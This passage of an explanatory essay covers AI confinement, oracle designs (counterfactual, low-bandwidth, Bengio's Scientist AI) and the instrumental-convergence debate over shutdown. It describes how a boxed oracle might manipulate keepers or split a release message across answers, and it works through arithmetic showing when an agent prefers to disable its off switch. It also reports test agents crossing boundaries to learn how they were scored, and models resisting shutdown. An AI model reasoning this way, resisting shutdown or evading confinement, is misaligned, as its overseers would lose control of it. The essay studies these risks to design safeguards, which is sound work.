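The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each participant donated after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence, although the fundraisers' company had been collecting for that charity for seven years.

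These results weaken the claim that a machine could never out-argue a well-prepared person. But the participants were not guarding anything, most had no reason to resist, and changing their minds about a policy had no consequences for them. A gatekeeper knows he is talking to an AI that may be trying to get out, and he would break an explicit duty by agreeing. Moving 13 points on an opinion scale is also different from making one irrevocable decision, and even the donation was at most £1 of money the participants had just received. The researchers instructed the systems to persuade, so the results don't show whether a confined AI would try.

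The average could also understate the risk. An AI that moves most people only slightly might move a few people a great deal, and a box with one keeper fails if that keeper is one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned system might sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this. A direct test would need keepers with real responsibilities and something to lose, and locks that did not really open.

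When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the effect had gone. Among the 2,782 people from the opinion studies who answered, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This fits SoundLogic's change of heart and is another argument for making keepers wait before they act. Waiting would not help if the AI could get an irreversible decision made within the hour.

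Keepers could also use the study's finding that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly their length and speed. Without those limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and it made little difference whether they were true. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims.

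Keepers could therefore weaken a persuasive machine by making it write slowly and briefly, and by having someone check its claims before the gatekeeper reads them. In the experiment, however, slowing the AI down only reduced its persuasiveness to about the level of the coached debaters, who were the most persuasive people in the study.

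## Is a machine safe if it only answers questions?

Keepers who do not trust themselves in a conversation with a machine could use it only as an oracle, asking it questions and reading the answers. An oracle can do its job inside the box, so nobody ever needs to release it. Several science-fiction writers of the 1940s and 1950s imagined such machines and had different ideas about what could go wrong.

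### Question-answering machines in fiction

In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), engineers link the computers of 96 billion inhabited planets into a single machine. One of them asks it whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one now, and when a man jumps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The engineers think of the machine as an oracle, but they have put no limit on what it can affect. Its power makes it dangerous whatever question they ask.

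Isaac Asimov's stories about Multivac, an enormous government computer, are more concerned with people's dependence on it. In "Franchise" (1955), Multivac questions one citizen and works out from his replies how the whole United States would have voted. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), it helps run the economy, advises the public and predicts crimes, but it is weary of humanity's problems and wants to die. When a boy asks how he can help his father, whom the authorities have detained, Multivac gives him instructions that would destroy it, and he follows them until officials stop him. This story is the closest of the group to the technical worry about oracles, because the machine acts through someone who trusts its answers.

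"The Machine That Won the War" (1961) makes fun of the same dependence. After a victory credited to Multivac, the chief programmer admits that he made up data because he could not trust the reports he received, and the man who interpreted the output admits that he changed it because he could not trust the machine. Their leader, who trusted neither, made his decisions by tossing a coin. Even a perfectly honest oracle would have been useless, because its data was invented.

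In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), the trouble comes from what people ask. Joe, a home computer terminal, develops a mind of its own and starts giving everyone on the network full answers to any question, including how to get away with murder. Joe means no harm and is trying to help. The authorities can't shut the network down because nobody remembers how to live without it.

Robert Sheckley's *Ask a Foolish Question* (1953) describes a machine that threatens nobody. Answerer, built by a vanished race, knows everything and is eager to share it but can respond only to valid questions. Beings who travel among the stars and spend their lives gathering a substance called purple ask what it is for. Two human scientists, one of them close to death, ask what life and death are. Every question rests on a false assumption, so the visitors leave with almost nothing. The story ends with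 the remark that "to ask a question you must already know most of the answer".

Answerer regrets that its builders did not let it clarify badly put questions. This ability would have made it more useful, but would also have given it influence over what its visitors wanted to know. The builders of a real oracle would face the same choice between a more useful machine and one with less influence over its users.

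No known document traces the technical work on oracles to any of these stories. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom, although Good used it in 1962.

### The 2012 paper and Bostrom's four types

A superintelligence with flawed goals would have great power over the future. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that solving this problem in general had proved considerably harder than expected, so they examined the narrower case of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

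A machine that only answers questions, or an oracle, should be easier to confine than an agent. It needs no machinery or network connection, so physical precautions that would make an agent useless would barely limit an oracle. People also have to act on an answer before it has any effect, which gives them time to get a second opinion.

"Thinking Inside the Box: Controlling and Using an Oracle AI" argues that limiting a machine to answering questions is not enough to make it safe. Such a machine, called an oracle, might trick, bribe or blackmail its keepers, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose effects gradually led to its release. The paper also discusses how to measure an oracle's accuracy and which questions would be safe to ask. Accuracy is hardest to measure on the questions for which people would most want a superintelligence, because they cannot check those answers themselves.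 One remedy the paper considers is utility indifference, which means setting a machine's goals so that it has nothing to gain by causing or preventing some event, such as its keepers switching it off. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Others were less hopeful. The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that a powerful optimisation process that does not share its makers' values is very frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* describes the related argument that an oracle must have some way to select the few correct beliefs from the many it could hold. This selection is an optimisation process with a goal, so the oracle already has something in common with an agent.

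A machine does not seem dangerous merely because it selects one answer out of many. Someone who fits a straight line to a set of measurements selects one line out of infinitely many, but the procedure gives nobody a reason to tamper with the measurements. The danger arises if the machine also selects its actions, including its answers, for their effects. Such a machine might try to obtain more computers in order to answer better, or steer people towards events that are easy to predict. The important question is therefore whether developers can build a machine that selects answers for how well they fit the evidence without also selecting its actions for their effects.

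In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with three other kinds of machine.

| Type | What it does | Can it work inside a box? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | answers a question | yes |
| Genie | carries out a command, then waits for the next one | only partly, since it has to act |
| Sovereign | pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for orders | no |
| Tool | does a task, like ordinary software, without goals of its own | possibly, depending on the design |

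The differences between oracles, genies and sovereigns are smaller than they look. An oracle's user can ask it how to build a genie. A genie could describe the expected result of a command and ask for confirmation before carrying it out, giving its owner some of an oracle's protection. But a designer could build the same preview into a sovereign.

Bostrom argued that even a tool, which seems the safest kind of machine because ordinary software does not scheme, could be unsafe. Solving hard problems, he wrote, would take a powerful search through possible solutions, and such a search can find one that nobody intended. He described an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search produced a circuit that met their test by acting as a radio receiver and picking up the signal from nearby computers, which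 the researchers had not thought to exclude.

Bostrom also saw a disadvantage in the oracle's obedience. Its owners could use it to gain power over everyone else, and it would not restrain them, because it answers whatever they ask.

### A forecast that changes the outcome

According to Herodotus, the oracle at Delphi told King Croesus of Lydia that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked the Persians. He attacked them and destroyed his own. The prophecy was true, and it helped cause his defeat by encouraging him to attack.

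A numerical forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even when it is unambiguous. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to an oracle's predictions. If people hear the prediction, a company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. Suppose a company would earn 6 if the oracle kept silent, and the oracle announces 6. The profit is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so announcing the forecast made it wrong.

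A better forecaster would allow for this effect, but each correction changes the profit again.

| Announced profit | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

Only a prediction of 10.5 comes true once it is published. If designers reward the oracle for its accuracy after publication, it will learn to announce 10.5, and the company will earn 75 per cent more than it otherwise would have. This can happen without anyone lying and without the oracle having a goal of helping the company.

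Some questions have more than one answer that would come true if announced. Suppose a bank is sound but would collapse if its depositors panicked. If the oracle announces a 95 per cent chance that the bank will survive, the depositors stay calm and the chance is 95 per cent. If it announces that the bank will certainly fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Both forecasts are honest, but a common scoring rule penalises the square of the error, and the average penalty would be 0.0475 for the first forecast and zero for the second. An oracle that chose its answers to get the best score would ruin the bank, because the bank's failure is easier to predict than its survival.

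An oracle that isn't trying to escape could still do great damage if its designers reward it for what happens after people read its answers. This problem differs from the one in the AI-box experiments, where the player wants to get out.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted designs that would be safe even on very pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that the oracle is as intelligent as anything could be, that escaping would give it the highest possible reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually free it. They also supposed that it has no other way out. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle gives the answer that frees it.

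The keepers could remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate them by switching it off before they read each answer, without giving it any reward. But then it would also have no reason to tell them anything useful.

The counterfactual oracle solves this with a kind of lottery. Each answer has a small, random chance of staying hidden from everyone. If the lottery hides an answer, an automatic system waits for the event in question, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the keepers end the oracle's run with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

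R = I_E × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity the keepers ask about, o is the oracle's answer and S is the scoring rule. E is the event that the answer stays hidden, and I_E is 1 if this happens and 0 if it does not.

S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets its best average score by reporting the value it expects. One such rule is −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error. If a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 gives an average score of −4. Answering 5 lowers the average to −5, and answering 8 lowers it to −8.

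Suppose each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being hidden from the keepers. Out of 1,000 answers, the keepers read about 990, and the automatic system scores the 10 or so that nobody reads. All of the oracle's reward comes from those 10. An answer that would charm or frighten the keepers gets no reward if they read it, and loses points for inaccuracy if they don't. Because the oracle has no information about which answers will be hidden, it gets the most reward by answering every question as if nobody would read the reply.

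For the company in the example, the counterfactual oracle's forecast is 6, the profit the company would make if nobody saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on all 26 companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because publication still changed the profits. For the bank, the oracle would forecast survival, since depositors who hear nothing have no reason to panic.

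A forecast of what would happen if nobody heard it can be what people need. If the oracle predicts that an epidemic would kill 10,000 people, and the authorities respond so well that only 500 die, the forecast has served its purpose. Such a forecast is less helpful to an investor who wants to know what the shares will be worth after it is announced.

The design has practical drawbacks. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being hidden and scored, a machine that learns only from scored answers would need about a million questions to collect 10,000 of them. Raising the chance speeds up learning but hides more answers from the keepers. The keepers can also ask only questions whose answers the automatic system can check without the keepers acting on them. If they ask whether a new drug works, somebody has to run the trial even when the answer stays hidden.

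If the lottery hides an answer, the keepers must also not put the same question to a second oracle out of curiosity. The first oracle may have predicted that they would. Its answer would then be a prediction about a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which could change the outcome.

The argument also assumes that the automatic system is secure and that the oracle cares only about the reward its designers defined. An oracle that had learned some other aim during training might accept a lower score to pursue that aim.

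### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The keepers draw up a list of safe replies, which may be only "yes" and "no", and the oracle has to choose one. If the keepers want a wider range of answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Like any limit on bits, this doesn't prevent the oracle from giving a false answer.

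The oracle gets its reward once the keepers have seen how good the answer was. For example, they might ask which company on a list will have the best-performing shares next week, and use the reward

R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies and r is the rank that the chosen one achieves. On a list of ten, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 8/9 for the second best and nothing for the worst.

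An oracle's answer can come true because people hear it and act on it. Investors who hear which shares the oracle has chosen may buy them and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely event likely by naming it, because the oracle then decides what happens.

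This design can handle some questions that an automatic system could not score. Suppose a charity wants to know which of 50 research projects to fund. It can fund the oracle's choice and a randomly picked project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Judges can compare the results entirely subjectively, which makes the method more flexible but also gives the oracle a reason to favour projects that impress them.

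The oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it maximized its total reward over many questions, it might send a dangerous message in harmless pieces. Two oracles could also do this together. Suppose the keepers consider five bits safe but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But if they have to see both halves before they can check either, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them released. The keepers can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before they ask for the second.

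### Scientist AI

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles would escape if they stood to gain from it, so the designs remove that incentive. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a predictor that never acquires goals. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They acknowledged that even an oracle can count as an agent, since its answers affect the world, and that its predictions might alter the outcomes it predicts.

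Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it had $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 his team released a formal version of the safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which blames unwanted goals on the way developers train current systems. These systems first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing their own aims, and then get rewards for answers that please their users.

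The proposed predictor would learn from human writing without imitating it. Before training, a separate process would label almost every sentence as something a particular source said. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the training data would record that the society made this claim in 2025. The predictor would separately assign a probability to the claim itself, based on everything else in the data. Similarly, if somebody in the data begs not to die, the plea would be evidence about the speaker, and the predictor would have no reason to adopt the wish.

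The other main requirement is that training never reward the predictor for what its answers cause. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data and judge it only by how well it accounts for that data. They could not choose between two versions by checking which made better forecasts after release, because this might favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true. They could use later records of what happened only as ordinary data for a new round of training. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested".

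Scientist AI could still predict its own influence. For the company, it would calculate the profit that would follow from announcing each possible figure, such as 6 or 7.8, and find that only a forecast of 10.5 comes true. For the bank, it would find two forecasts that come true, and a separate program would choose between them using rules that people have written and can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. Somebody has to be responsible for those rules. The counterfactual oracle avoids having to choose between forecasts by describing a world in which nobody receives its answer.

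### What the safety theorem proves

Even if training never rewards harmful behaviour, it might produce a harmful predictor by accident. The paper's central theorem puts a limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If predictors were generated at random, before any training, and grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If at most one in a billion predictors in every group were dangerous and training multiplied this share by no more than 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

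These figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues have not measured the real ones. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of false answers, and very few of the ways to be wrong fit such a pattern. To hide a plot, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many answers that are consistent with one another. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

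Bengio and colleagues say that their proof takes only a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in showing that the two numbers are small. Almost all random networks are useless as predictors, so nobody can study the groups that matter most, those with very accurate members, by generating networks at random. Training might also favour dangerous predictors indirectly, for example if a network that is good at predicting schemers has most of what it needs to scheme. Bengio and colleagues recognise this kind of accidental link, which C is supposed to measure. They also concede that a hidden planner inside the network might explain itself coherently while distorting a few critical answers, though they expect such distortions to be extremely rare for the same reasons.

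LawZero says in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the chance of producing a dangerous system is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". The qualification matters because the paper sets out what the labelling process has to achieve but gives no finished method for it, so the argument is about a design that has not yet been tested as a complete system. The predictor is also "honest" only in the sense that it reports what the data support, so it can still be wrong if the data are poor, as they were for Multivac's programmers.

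### When users turn answers into actions

A predictor without goals can still become part of a system that has them. A user could ask which of ten actions is most likely to raise a company's profit, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps continuously without the user. Combining the program's goal with the predictor's intelligence makes an agent. Companies have a strong incentive to build such agents because customers pay for systems that use tools and finish tasks. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule this out.

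They reply that any agency should be in separate code that people can read, with the predictor acting as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, the guardrail estimates how likely a specified harm would be with and without it. If the answer or action would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount, the system blocks it. For example, a guardrail that allowed the odds only to double would block an answer that raised the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, because the odds would rise about tenfold.

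Ten answers that each raised the odds by half would each pass this guardrail, but together they would raise the odds almost 58-fold if their effects multiplied. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use. They have to assume that the guardrail would keep an ideal predictor within this limit, because the rule for single answers does not guarantee it.

The predictor could also check the actions of other companies' agents, a use that Be Giant emphasises. Bengio gave a reason for wanting such a check in his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, about recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks. But an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes is in effect searching for the predictor's mistakes. The safety argument leaves such hostile questions for later work, along with the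 safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

The reply therefore addresses the risk of a scheming machine better than the risk of a determined user. Goals kept in readable code are easier to find than goals inside a neural network, and an honest estimate of harm helps anyone who wants to avoid it. But a user who controls the whole system can remove the guardrail, and the paper excludes deliberate misuse from its scope. An honest predictor in place of Leinster's Joe would still help people get away with murder unless its owners had fitted a guardrail and listed murder as a harm.

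## Why would a machine try to get out?

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, without needing to explain why, that an oracle would gain by escaping. Novelists and film-makers usually have to give their machines a motive, because audiences expect a character to want something.

### What fictional machines want

Ava in *Ex Machina* seems to want freedom for its own sake. She tells Caleb that if she could go anywhere, she would go to a busy street junction and watch people, and the film ends with her at one. She also has a practical reason to leave, since Nathan intends to wipe her memory.

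The computer AM in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) acts from hatred. The American, Russian and Chinese governments each build a computer to run a world war. One of them becomes conscious, joins with the others and kills everyone except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. According to the narrator, AM hates people because they gave it a mind but no way to move about or belong anywhere. This confinement is part of how AM was built, so nobody could end it by letting AM out.

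HAL's motive in *2001* is mixed. In the film, HAL tells the astronaut outside the ship that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it", but later, as the astronaut disconnects its memory, it says that it is afraid. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name (1968), HAL breaks down because it was built to report information accurately, yet its orders require it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. This conflict causes it to make errors, which lead people to consider disconnecting it. HAL takes disconnection for death, because it has never slept and does not know that it could wake again. It decides to remove the crew and finish the mission alone.

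Colossus, by contrast, is carrying out its assignment. People built it to prevent war, and it takes control of them as the surest way to do so.

A designer could try to build a machine without Ava's longing or AM's hatred, and to avoid HAL's motive by giving the machine consistent orders. Colossus would still be dangerous, because its motive comes from the job itself. The technical argument about machine motives is broader, claiming that almost any job could give a machine a motive to escape.

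### From a goal to a reason for staying switched on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he said that such a robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and "basically behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

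The robot needs no feelings to do this. It has to choose actions by their expected effect on its chess and predict that it will play no chess while it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, applies the same reasoning to copies of the robot, computing resources, better algorithms and the goal itself. The robot should get or keep any of these that lead to more or better chess. He reports that some people in his audiences stood up and shouted objections, and others accused him of treating machines as human. He answers that the reasoning covers anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies and insect hives. He allows for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

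Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument a more careful form, which has roughly these steps:

1. Almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine will therefore not necessarily want what people want.
2. Suppose that an agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
3. In many situations, the agent is more likely to achieve that goal if it still exists later, still has the goal, and has more knowledge, better technology and more resources.
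4. An intelligent agent will probably recognise this.
5. Agents with very different final goals are therefore likely to pursue the same instrumental goals.

Bostrom's argument starts with the orthogonality thesis and concludes with the instrumental convergence thesis. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, he pointed out, but many people do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with other things they want.

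Bostrom's argument can be applied to a box, though it does not mention one. An agent has an instrumental reason to leave a box if its keepers can use the box to switch it off, change its goals or limit its computing power, and if leaving would help its goals more than hurt them. Software could leave by sending out a copy of itself. Bostrom notes that a program able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular machine, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

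The argument also assumes that the agent compares its options consistently and picks the best. Omohundro defended this assumption by describing someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. He expected self-improving machines to remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom was less sure that they would remove them all, because some do an agent little harm if nobody exploits them.

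### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 98 per cent chance of finishing its task if nobody can interrupt it, and a 90 per cent chance if its operators can. If it assigns a value of 1 to finishing and 0 to every other outcome, its expected values are 0.98 and 0.90, so it prefers that nobody can interrupt it.

The calculation is the same whether the agent is folding laundry or searching for a cure for cancer, and the agent doesn't need to fear death or resent its operators to have this preference. But the result assumes that the agent values only finishing its task.

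| What the agent values | If operators can interrupt it | If it disables the switch | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing, and nothing else | 0.90 | 0.98 | disabling the switch |
| Finishing, with a cost of 0.05 for interfering | 0.90 | 0.93 | disabling the switch |
| Finishing, with a cost of 0.10 for interfering | 0.90 | 0.88 | leaving the switch alone |
| Finishing, with compensation of 0.98 for an interruption | 0.98 | 0.98 | neither |
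| Finishing, with compensation of 1 for an interruption | 0.982 | 0.98 | leaving the switch working, or pressing it |

A penalty for interference works only if it is greater than what the agent gains by interfering, which is 0.08 here. A penalty of 0.5 is enough for one task, but not if the agent expects to do seven such tasks and can disable the switch once for all of them, because it then gains 0.56. *The Shutdown Problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives the general rule that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate a shutdown button.

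In the published version of *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about such agents. In his model, an agent can try to prevent people from pressing the button, leave it alone, or try to press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it reliably tries to prevent the pressing. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed, it reliably tries to press it. One of his conditions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, so the theorem need not hold for an agent that is averse to tampering. The difficulty, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes from Thornley, is whether the agent's aversion will always outweigh what it gains by tampering.

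Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the machine's reward to zero. If the agent in the example cares only about this reward, it would need better than a 92 per cent chance of getting away with interference, because 0.92 × 0.98 is about 0.90. This is a strong deterrent while an interruption is unlikely. But if the operators have already decided to stop the agent, it expects no reward for complying, so even a 1 per cent chance of getting away with resistance is better. HAL is in this position once the astronauts have agreed to disconnect it, so keepers cannot rely on the rule when they most need it.

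### Indifference and bounded tasks

A simple form of utility indifference, the remedy from the 2012 paper on oracles, compensates the agent for being shut down with exactly what it would otherwise have expected. Too little compensation leaves the agent with a reason to resist shutdown, and too much gives it a reason to cause its own. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown switch or warn anyone about it.

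Indifference can also make an agent less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in a grid world without favouring longer games over shorter ones. The agents could press a button that delayed the end of the game. They learned to collect coins very efficiently in games of either length, but chose between the lengths roughly at random. If a short game yielded one coin and a long one yielded ten, an ordinary agent would extend the game and collect ten, while an agent that chose each length half the time would average 5.5.

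A bounded task reduces the incentive without necessarily removing it. If a task takes a minute and has a one in 10,000 chance of being interrupted, disabling the switch raises the chance of finishing by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and almost any drawback would outweigh this. Limiting the amount of work is less reliable. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count and acquire more resources for further checks, because each check makes success very slightly more certain. It would stop only if it had something better to do or if checking had some drawback.

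The conclusion also changes if the agent cares about what people want and treats a request to stop as information. Suppose finishing is worth 1 if the result is good and −10 if it is a disaster. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, finishing has an expected value of 0.89. If a request to stop raises that chance to 20 per cent, the value falls to −1.2, and stopping is better. This idea comes from earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Thorstad uses it to argue that theorems about what an agent prefers before it is asked to stop do not show what it will do afterwards. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. The argument does not apply to an agent that is sure its keepers are mistaken.

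### Do trained systems have goals of this kind?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, argued in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that intelligent machines would have no inbuilt drive to preserve themselves, because animals got their survival instinct from evolution and AI did not evolve. Intelligence alone probably does not produce that instinct, but Omohundro and Bostrom did not say that it does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American that a machine would try to preserve itself because it has a purpose, even if the drive is neither innate nor built in by people. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it is "dead".

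In an online debate with Russell, also in 2019, LeCun answered more directly that the robot has no further reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. These points correspond to the bounded task and the penalty for interference in the worked example. Both men can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree mainly about how likely designers are to get the safeguards right.

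Human Progress makes a similar case and points out that no chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. This is true, but an ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board and cannot represent the switch, whereas Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes its plug. The example does show that great skill at reaching a goal is not enough to make a machine protect itself. The machine also needs some model of itself in the world and actions that affect its survival.

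Human Progress also doubts that AI systems will have lasting goals that apply in every context, as animals do. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) makes the related point that Bostrom seems to suppose only that a superintelligence could have stable, overriding final goals, which does not make such goals likely. But the worked example needs a goal that lasts only as long as one task. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that developers can already build agents from language models that have few goals of their own, with the user supplying the objective.

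Evidence from current systems is limited. Thorstad reports that some models kept working on a task after learning that they were about to be shut down, and that clearer instructions removed this behaviour in some of the tests. He doubts that such results are good evidence of what far more capable systems would do in a real catastrophe.

### Philosophers against the convergence thesis

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer from something's usefulness that an agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. He then imagines a superintelligent agent with desires chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more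 choices later, but he finds no bias towards its own survival.

This is consistent with the worked example, which gives a different answer because it starts from a different goal. The agent in the example values only finishing its task, whereas an agent with random desires might value anything that could happen, including the interruption itself. The example's assumption seems closer to how people use AI systems, since they generally want the systems to finish something.

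The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets an agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten. But the world can continue in many different ways after a machine stops, so there is no obvious reason to treat shutdown as a single outcome.

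Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to connect such counting to training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, however those rewards treat new situations. For each set that favours shutdown, they could construct others that favour staying on, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Modern systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, though not perfectly, so their training on requests to stop should affect how they respond to an unfamiliar request.

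In a second paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that an agent's other values can outweigh an instrumental goal. More money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In the worked example, such values would count against interference. He adds that GPT-4o, asked to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, refused to give people tumours to speed up research. Its refusal is reassuring about what the model understands, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act during a task.

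Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute another part of the thesis in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a rational agent has less reason to resist retraining, but it could still have a reason to prevent an interruption that leaves its goals unchanged.

Tarsney partially defends the thesis against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. He proves that power, in several precise senses, is useful for most randomly chosen goals, but also that in many decisions the options cannot be clearly ranked by power. In those cases, one cannot use the thesis to predict what an agent will do without knowing what it wants. He expects the thesis to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on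 the thesis but similarly concedes to Gallow that it establishes "an incentive, not a prediction".

Thorstad mainly challenges the claim that AI systems are likely to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. That claim needs much stronger support than the claim that a particular agent might interfere with its off switch. Keepers can have good reason to take some precautions against such interference even if they find permanent disempowerment implausible.

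### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an AI evaluation organisation, judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. If this is right, the agents crossed a boundary because something on the other side was useful for their task. This fits the instrumental account much better than it fits Ava's longing or AM's hatred.

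METR inferred the agents' motive from what they did and wrote. That evidence does not show that they wanted to remain outside, feared shutdown or had any goal that would outlast the test, since training that rewards high scores could produce the same conduct without such a goal. But the agents went beyond the test's limits even though it was a bounded task. LeCun's coffee robot may have no reason to resist after it has delivered the coffee, but its keepers also have to consider what it might do to get the coffee.

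## Does the danger begin only when the machine gets out?

The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) never leaves the mountain where its makers installed it. It takes over the world with powers that the American government deliberately gave it, including control of the country's missiles. The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) changes many plot details but keeps this premise. An AI box would not have prevented the disaster in either version unless it had also denied the machine control of the missiles.

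### Colossus in the novel and the film

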